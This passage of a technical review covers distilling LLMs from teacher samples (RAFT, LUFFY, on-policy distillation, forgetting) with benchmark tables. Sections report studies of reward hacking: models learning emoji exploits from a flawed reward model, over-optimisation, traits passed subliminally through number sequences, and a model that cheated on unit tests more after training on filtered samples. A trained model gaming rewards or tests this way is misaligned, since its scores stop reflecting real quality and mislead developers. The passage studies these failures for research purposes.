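where $r$ is the share of samples that are wrong, $u$ is the number of different wrong final answers, and $\alpha$ here is a separate setting for this method. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a problem on which 8 of 16 samples fail. If the failures give four different answers, $r u$ is 2 and the training answer includes two wrong attempts. If they all give the same answer, $r u$ is 0.5, which rounds down to zero, and the student sees only the correct solution.

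The table compares TrajFusion with SFT on the same correct solutions alone. The figures are average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Student | Training examples | Correct solutions only | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2 | 52.3 |

TrajFusion did better in all four comparisons, with smaller gains on the larger dataset. Its training answers are longer, so the student trains on more tokens per problem. A separate test with LLaMA3-8B controls for part of this by fixing the average number of wrong attempts at 1.13 per example. Training on attempts with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for attempts that repeated the most common wrong answer. This suggests that the content of the mistakes matters as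 well as the extra text.

Fused answers may also reduce exposure mismatch, because the student trains on examples of how to continue after a failed attempt. But the failed attempts come from the teacher, and the student may fail in different ways. The student also learns to write the wrong attempts, because the loss covers every token. The teachers in these experiments had seven billion parameters, about the same as the students, so we don't know how well the method works with a much larger teacher.

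### Whose wrong answers are most useful

Wrong answers can come from the student or from smaller models as well as from the teacher. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two sources, using Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each student first trained on GPT-4o's correct solutions to about 76,000 programming problems, then trained with DPO on another 24,000 problems. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer in every pair, and only the source of the rejected answer varied. Every rejected program failed at least one unit test.

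The figures are the percentage of 5,000 test problems solved, averaged over four attempts. The third column is a control in which the student trains on the chosen answers from the second stage but not the rejected ones.

| Student | After first stage | More SFT | DPO, original student's errors | DPO, fine-tuned student's errors | DPO, best smaller model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
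| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

For students up to 32B, training on their own errors was worse than ignoring errors. Errors from smaller models helped every student. The last column shows the best of several smaller models, so it slightly overstates the gain a developer could expect without testing them all. But all 18 combinations of student and smaller Qwen model beat both kinds of self-generated errors. Generating the errors with the smaller models took 0.9% to 50.1% of the compute that the original student would have needed.

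Cai and colleagues then changed the rejected text to find out what made it useful. For the 14B student, meaningless text of the same length gave 60.9%, the same as more SFT. Real incorrect programs paired with the wrong problems gave 62.0%, and shuffling the code tokens in those programs still gave 61.7%. Incorrect programs paired with the right problems gave 62.6%. Much of the benefit therefore did not come from learning about a specific mistake.

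The other factor was the wrong answer's probability under the student model. In a test that drew eight wrong programs per problem from a 1.5B model, the 14B student scored 63.1% with the less probable ones and 61.9% with the more probable ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that a student's own errors are often so similar to correct answers that DPO has little useful contrast to learn from. This is consistent with the collapse in reinforcement distillation, where lowering the probability of wrong solutions also affected correct ones.

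These results seem to conflict with *More is Less*, in which training on pairs of a stronger model's answer and the student's own answer taught the student superficial differences between them. However, that work tested safety, while Cai and colleagues tested programs. Cai and colleagues' students had also already learned GPT-4o's style in the first stage, so style may have been less useful for telling the answers apart. The study did not use GPT-4o's failures as rejected answers, which would be the closest test of what RAFT discards.

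### When the score is wrong

All of these methods need a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, and a reward model is often wrong. Random errors do limited harm. Suppose a score $s$ is the true quality $q$ plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \bar q + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \bar s)$$

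where $\bar q$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in score is real, but the highest-scored answer is still better than average.

Dong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to their reward model's scores. In one version, every score got noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a second, only a fifth of the prompts got noise, and in a third, only a fifth of the individual answers did. The noise in those last two versions also included a random upward or downward shift. RAFT's training curves stayed close to those from the run without added noise, while PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward.

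Systematic errors are more dangerous because selection amplifies them. An early version of RAFT's reward model wrongly favoured answers with emoji and the # symbol. The model being trained soon started putting both at random positions in its answers.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen so quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an emoji and the reward model always ranks those answers first. With $K = 32$, the chance that at least one sample has an emoji is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 28%, so 28% of the kept answers have one. If the model then learns to use emojis at that rate, nearly all the answers kept in the next round will have one.

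Most exploits are harder to see than emoji, so Dong and colleagues also tested two weaker reward models, built on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained models against the scores of each and tracked a more trusted score from their three-billion-parameter reward model. Both scores rose at first, but later the trusted score fell while the training score kept rising or stayed roughly level. This reward over-optimisation happened with both RAFT and PPO.

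With the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT's trusted score peaked much higher than PPO's, then fell a lot. The decline was much smaller with the GPT-Neo reward model, whose scores agreed better with the trusted model's. The trusted score usually began to fall when the training score slowed or levelled off, so Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early. Training until the reward levels off, which is RAFT's basic rule, can therefore go on too long. The trusted model is also imperfect, so true quality may have started to fall earlier.

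### How a teacher passes on its exploits

A student that trains on a frozen teacher's samples avoids some of this amplification. In the emoji example, its target stays at 28% however many rounds it trains, because the teacher does not change. But this protection disappears if the teacher was itself trained against a flawed reward model, because it might already put an emoji in almost every answer.

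Ranking with the same reward model would not remove the fault, because that model would score the emoji highly again. A different reward model could help if some of the $K$ answers had no emoji, but not if they all contained emoji. When a developer trains several sizes of model on the same samples, every model learns to imitate the fault.

The developer can, however, inspect the whole dataset before any student trains on it. Dong and colleagues caught the emoji problem because the diversity measures of the kept answers dropped quickly, and they fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected answers. They also suggest reading the answers kept from the starting model before choosing a sampling temperature, because high temperatures can produce random symbols.

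Comparing the kept answers with the discarded ones can reveal which features the reward model scores highly. In the example, 28% of the kept answers contain an emoji, compared with about 0.15% of the discarded ones, so counting emoji would reveal the preference for them. If the teacher uses emoji in every answer, this comparison can't reveal the preference, and the developer needs answers from people or from the teacher's earlier checkpoints for comparison.

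These checks work best for faults that are easy to count. Flattery or a confident false claim may not change word counts or diversity measures much. A second reward model can flag answers whose two scores differ sharply, but it will miss any error that both models share. People still need to read some of the answers, especially those with the highest scores.

### Style without ability

A student can also learn the wrong things from good answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks the training data did not cover well. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more readily than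 its factual accuracy.

Reward ranking may not help with this, because a reward model trained on human preferences can make the same mistake as those raters. A student could then imitate the teacher's style, score well and still give wrong answers. The 0.53 reward advantage that GPT-Neo gained from LLaMA's samples does not show how much of the difference came from style.

Imitation looks more effective in later work, at least in maths and code. DeepSeek's 32B student did well on AIME 2024 after training on the teacher's samples, and a fluent style can't produce correct answers to competition problems. The student had a stronger base model than the 2023 students, and much of its training data was long, verifier-checked reasoning. Its results are compatible with the 2023 findings, which also showed that imitation works better on tasks that the data covers heavily. They don't show that the student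 gained knowledge on subjects outside its training data.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some traits can pass to a student through text that has no visible connection to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, a system prompt told the teacher that it loved owls, and the teacher wrote sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything that broke the number format. After training on the remaining sequences, the student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies also passed through number sequences and written reasoning, and animal preferences passed through code.

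A reward model that scored these sequences would find nothing wrong with them. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

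$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can therefore never point away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. This guarantee doesn't hold if the models start from different weights, because most of the difference between their outputs then comes from their separate pretraining. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student had different base models.

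A larger teacher and its student normally have different starting models, so off-policy RAFT should be less exposed to this problem than training on self-generated samples. The risk returns when the samples come from an earlier checkpoint of the student, another fine-tuned version of the same model, or the student itself with extra instructions.

### Hacking learned from correct answers

Extra instructions when generating samples can cause problems even if the filter makes no mistakes. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) used programming tasks on which a model could cheat by writing code that passed a particular test without solving the problem. They had the model generate answers under a system prompt that encouraged cheating, removed every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the system prompt. The model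 cheated more often after training than before.

The filter scored the final code correctly, but the reasoning before it still contained more discussion of tests and ways to cheat. The model learned that reasoning along with the honest solution.

Dong and colleagues suggested the same training procedure for getting better samples, and ThinkSafe used it for refusals. ThinkSafe's instructions encouraged the behaviour the researchers wanted, whereas the instructions in this experiment encouraged cheating. Removing the cheating answers was not enough to undo the influence of those instructions.

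The experiment used the same model as generator and student, so it does not show whether a larger teacher would pass on the same habit. A larger teacher could plausibly do so through its written reasoning, because a student can imitate that reasoning whatever weights it started from. A developer who trains on a teacher's reasoning should therefore check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

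## Bringing the smaller model's own samples back into training

A student that trains only on a teacher's answers gets no practice with its own mistakes, but it may never write a correct answer to learn from if it trains only on its own. The three main ways to combine the two are to train on the teacher's answers first and the student's afterwards, to mix both in every batch, and to have the student write answers that the teacher grades.

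### Teacher samples first, the student's own second

The simplest combination needs a file of teacher answers, a set of prompts and a way to score new answers:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's best or correct answers.
2. Have the student write $K$ answers to each prompt, and score them.
3. Update the student on those answers with RAFT or reinforcement learning, then repeat step 2 with the updated student.

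The first step, training on teacher samples, makes the student more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. With a verifier, neither RAFT nor GRPO gets a training signal from a prompt if all $K$ answers are wrong. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of producing a correct answer in eight samples. If training on teacher samples raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on hard maths problems without this step, and its training reward collapsed to zero.

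The later steps train the student to continue its own text, which reduces exposure mismatch. Reinforcement learning also makes the student's wrong answers less probable. RAFT doesn't, but some of the answers it keeps may show the student recovering from an early mistake.

*Marathoner* used this sequence, and Yan and colleagues tested its stages separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The teacher data was about 45,000 maths problems, each with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six maths benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge:

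| Training | Maths | Other subjects | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | – |
| SFT on teacher samples | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| Reinforcement learning on own samples | 45.5 | 57.3 | not given |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |

The sequence gave the best maths score of the three, but its score on other subjects was 12.5 points below that of reinforcement learning alone. The second stage did not undo the narrowing from the first. It also took a lot of compute, because the student had learned to give very long answers like the teacher's and generated them throughout reinforcement learning.

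Another weakness of the sequence is that the second stage no longer uses the teacher's answers, so the student learns nothing from problems it still never solves.

### Teacher answers in the student's batches

Yan and colleagues keep the teacher's answers in use throughout training. Their method, LUFFY, changes GRPO as follows:

1. The student writes seven answers to a prompt, and the trainer adds one saved answer from DeepSeek-R1.
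2. A verifier gives each of the eight answers a 1 or a 0. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's average.
3. The trainer applies the usual clipped update to the student's answers and a differently weighted update to the teacher's.

If all seven of the student's answers are wrong, the average score is 1/8, so the teacher's answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the student's has −0.125. Ordinary GRPO would have had eight wrong answers and made no update. If six of the seven are right, the teacher's advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven are right, it is zero, so the teacher's answer has less effect on the update as the student learns to solve the problem.

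The weighting in step 3 is harder to get right. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability for each token to 1 to avoid computing it for the importance weight. The weight is then $\pi_t$, the student's probability for the token, and they drop the clipping. As with other importance weights, teacher tokens that have a low probability under the student then have almost no effect on training. In their tests, training reinforced teacher tokens that were already likely under the student, and the student's answers quickly lost variety.

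They fixed this by replacing $\pi_t$ in the objective with

$$f(\pi_t) = \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_t + 0.1}$$

Differentiating shows how strongly each token now pulls on the student's log-probability. SFT gives every token a weight of 1:

| Student's probability for the teacher's token | SFT | Plain ratio | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
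| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The method multiplies these weights by the answer's advantage. The student learns most from tokens it considers possible but unlikely, and less from those it already expects or would almost never write. Yan and colleagues prove that their weighted gradient converges, but the proof assumes the weights have a lower limit above zero. The version they trained has no such limit, so the support for the method is mostly experimental.

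LUFFY scored 50.1% on the maths benchmarks, 4.6 points above reinforcement learning alone and 1.9 above the two-stage sequence, and took 616 GPU hours to train. On the other subjects it scored 57.8%, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. When Yan and colleagues trained it for as long as the two-stage sequence, the maths score barely changed, but the score on other subjects rose to 61.8%. Three-quarters of that rise came from one benchmark, GPQA Diamond.

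Simpler mixtures did worse. Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss on the teacher's answers scored 40.1% on maths, below either method alone. Training on mixed batches without the function $f$ brought quick gains at first but ended about level with reinforcement learning alone. LUFFY also beat reinforcement learning alone on three other students, by 3.6 to 8.0 points. On the hard problems where Llama's reward had collapsed, the reward rose steadily with LUFFY.

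LUFFY keeps much of the saving from sampling the teacher only once, because it reads the teacher's answers from a file. However, it takes about three times as many GPU hours as SFT and needs a verifier. The teacher also gives no feedback on the student's own attempts, so a wrong 5,000-token answer gets a single reward of 0, with no indication of where it went wrong.

### The student writes and the teacher grades

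On-policy distillation gives that indication. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes answers, and the trainer records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher processes each answer in one pass, and the trainer records the teacher's probability for the same tokens.
3. The trainer subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's at each token and uses the difference as that token's advantage.
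4. The student takes a reinforcement learning step, then writes new answers.

With $\pi$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, this minimises the reverse KL at each position of the student's text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

For example, suppose a question asks how many pencils are in three boxes of 12, and the student writes "3 + 12 = 15". The student assigns "+" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher assigns it 0.05. The advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.6)$, or −2.48, so the update makes "+" much less probable. The student assigns "15" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher assigns it 0.95, so its advantage is 0.05. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because 15 is the right way to continue "3 + 12 =". Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real example about ice cubes in a frying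 pan. The teacher assigned low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong answer at the end.

DAGGER, a 2010 algorithm for imitation learning, had a teacher label the situations the student encountered. Two papers from 2023 applied this idea to language models. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues, trains on the student's own samples and allows several measures of the difference between student and teacher. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, uses the reverse KL divergence.

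Alibaba's Qwen team made on-policy distillation part of its "strong-to-weak" training of small Qwen3 models in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these figures from the Qwen3 report, with scores in per cent:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher samples | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

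On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning and used a tenth of the GPU hours. But those hours exclude training the teacher, and reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab then tried to reproduce the result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 answers from QwQ-32B, which brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated from the trend in its SFT runs that SFT alone would need two million prompts to reach 70%. The additional SFT would take nine times as much compute as the distillation, or about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to generate the answers.

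The savings are uncertain because nobody ran the two-million-prompt comparison, and ten points on AIME is only three problems. The company also sells the training service it used. By the company's figures, the initial SFT, which involved generating 400,000 teacher answers and training on them, took about seven times as much compute as the on-policy distillation that followed.

The company's compute estimate assumes a 32B teacher, but the actual teacher was Qwen3-8B. This is another case in which a smaller teacher worked slightly better than a larger one.

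In a separate test, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, and the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute. This again leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher. The test shows that copying a skill from a model that has it can take far less compute than finding it by trial and error.

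### What on-policy distillation gives up

Unlike RAFT, on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities and usually a shared tokenizer, which rules out many commercial models as teachers.

The amount of data can also be a problem. The version above needs one teacher probability per token, but some versions use the teacher's 512 most probable tokens at every position, which is about five million numbers for a 10,000-token answer. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a training framework that reduces the data transferred by using sparse scoring. In its first test, a Qwen3.5 student trained with no task reward learned a teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance.

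Training students on their own samples removes the advantage of sampling the teacher once and reusing its answers. A developer with students of three sizes has to have the teacher score three sets of answers, and new ones after every update. Scoring a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating it, but scoring is much faster in practice because the teacher can process a whole answer in parallel.

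There is also no reward filter. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable", since a student can only lower it by doing what the teacher would do. But this doesn't protect the student from learning the teacher's bad habits. For example, a teacher that learned to put emoji in every answer will give high probabilities to the student's emoji.

Researchers have not settled how reliable the token grades are. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a paper on the method's failures, calls the token-level estimate surprisingly brittle on long tasks. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, by Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, says it remains unclear when the teacher's signal helps and when it harms.

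### Problems the student never solves

On-policy distillation can correct the student's own outputs, but it has trouble teaching the student to produce text it never writes. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 0.001 under the student. The gradient on that token's raw score is about 0.9 under the forward KL but only about 0.009 under the reverse KL, where it is multiplied by the student's small probability.

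*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats problems differently depending on whether the student can solve them. Before training, the teacher and student each answer every problem eight times. If only the teacher ever succeeds, the student has a "knowledge gap", and training uses the forward KL. If both succeed but the teacher does so more often, the student has a "precision gap", and training uses the reverse KL. The method, TS-OPD, skips all other problems. In both cases, the student writes the text used for training.

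TS-OPD also trains on only some tokens. For knowledge gaps, it picks positions where the two models' predictions differ most and the teacher is confident. For precision gaps, it picks tokens that the teacher rejects most strongly and adds a term that keeps the student's answers varied.

The teacher was Qwen3-8B after GRPO, and the training set was the 7,496 problems of MATH. The smallest student had a knowledge gap on 23% of them and a precision gap on 54%. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks, in per cent:

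| Student | GRPO without a teacher | Reverse KL on all problems | Forward KL on all problems | TS-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.0 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.5 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 54.3 |

TS-OPD scored highest for every student, but it beat the next best method by only 1 to 2 points, and most results come from a single training run. A check on the test problems supports the reasoning behind TS-OPD. When Chen, Shao and colleagues trained on the same selected problems with one loss for all of them, the 0.6B student solved 46% of its knowledge-gap test problems at least once with the forward KL, against 40% with the reverse KL. With the reverse KL, it got worse on 13% of precision-gap problems, against 17% with the forward KL.

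Skipping problems by itself lowered the 4B student's score from 52.3% to 47.7% with the reverse KL throughout. This was partly because the student took only 27 training steps instead of 118.

The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of loss. When the teacher was Qwen3-8B before GRPO training, every form of distillation did worse than training the student directly with GRPO. The 1.7B and 4B students could outscore that teacher by training on their own samples, so imitating it limited their scores.

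Even with the forward KL, the teacher grades text that began with the student's mistakes, and the student may never train on a complete correct solution, which teacher samples do provide. Chen, Shao and colleagues mention another method, TREK, that trains on verified teacher solutions only for prompts the student rarely solves, then returns to GRPO. This is close to using off-policy RAFT on the hard prompts and reinforcement learning on the rest.

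### Forgetting

Training on one task can damage a model's other skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared GRPO with SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, which is close to off-policy RAFT with a verifier. Each student trained on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The gain is the improvement on that task in points, and the drop is the average loss on the others, which included maths and safety tests:

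| Student and task | Gain, teacher samples | Drop, teacher samples | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

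Teacher samples gave the larger gain in three of the six cases, but the average drop was 25 points, compared with half a point for GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the student also learned less of the target task.

Self-generated samples also caused forgetting when the student wrote them all before training. The two smallest students lost an average of 17 points with these samples and 21 with the teacher's, though the teacher's samples caused the smaller drop in three of the six cases. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues had Qwen students write new answers at the start of every epoch, as in RAFT, the students at least roughly matched the target-task scores from training on teacher samples, with little or no forgetting.

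*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) has a similar result for Qwen2.5-3B trained on maths, science and tool use. On the science task, SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the student caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from an outside model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Forgetting therefore depended more on whether the samples were fresh than on whether training used wrong answers.

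Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far the student moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. That distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. No correct answers are closer to a model than its own, as the formula from Lee and colleagues also implies, so repeated small steps on them tend to keep the student near its start. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Off-policy data therefore need not be harmful if it stays close enough to what the student already does.

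Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. In one case, a 1B Llama student moved further when trained on teacher samples than on its own, but forgot less. In a simulation with simple bell curves, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

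Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-32B answer general chat prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers without filtering them. The model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each finite batch changes the model slightly, so the saved answers are no longer samples from the current model. This agrees with the finding that samples need refreshing, and it means that a saved set of the student's own answers is not a safe substitute for fresh ones.

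Most of these experiments trained on a single narrow task, so they probably overstate the forgetting in a broader training run. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, with and without chat data mixed in. With documents alone, the model's IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the data was chat answers written by the original Qwen3-8B, the score fell only to 79%. These answers preserved the model's chat skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

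On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then repaired most of the remaining damage. The score recovered to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. A developer who has trained a student on another model's samples could try the same repair, since the original student is available as a teacher and uses the same tokenizer.
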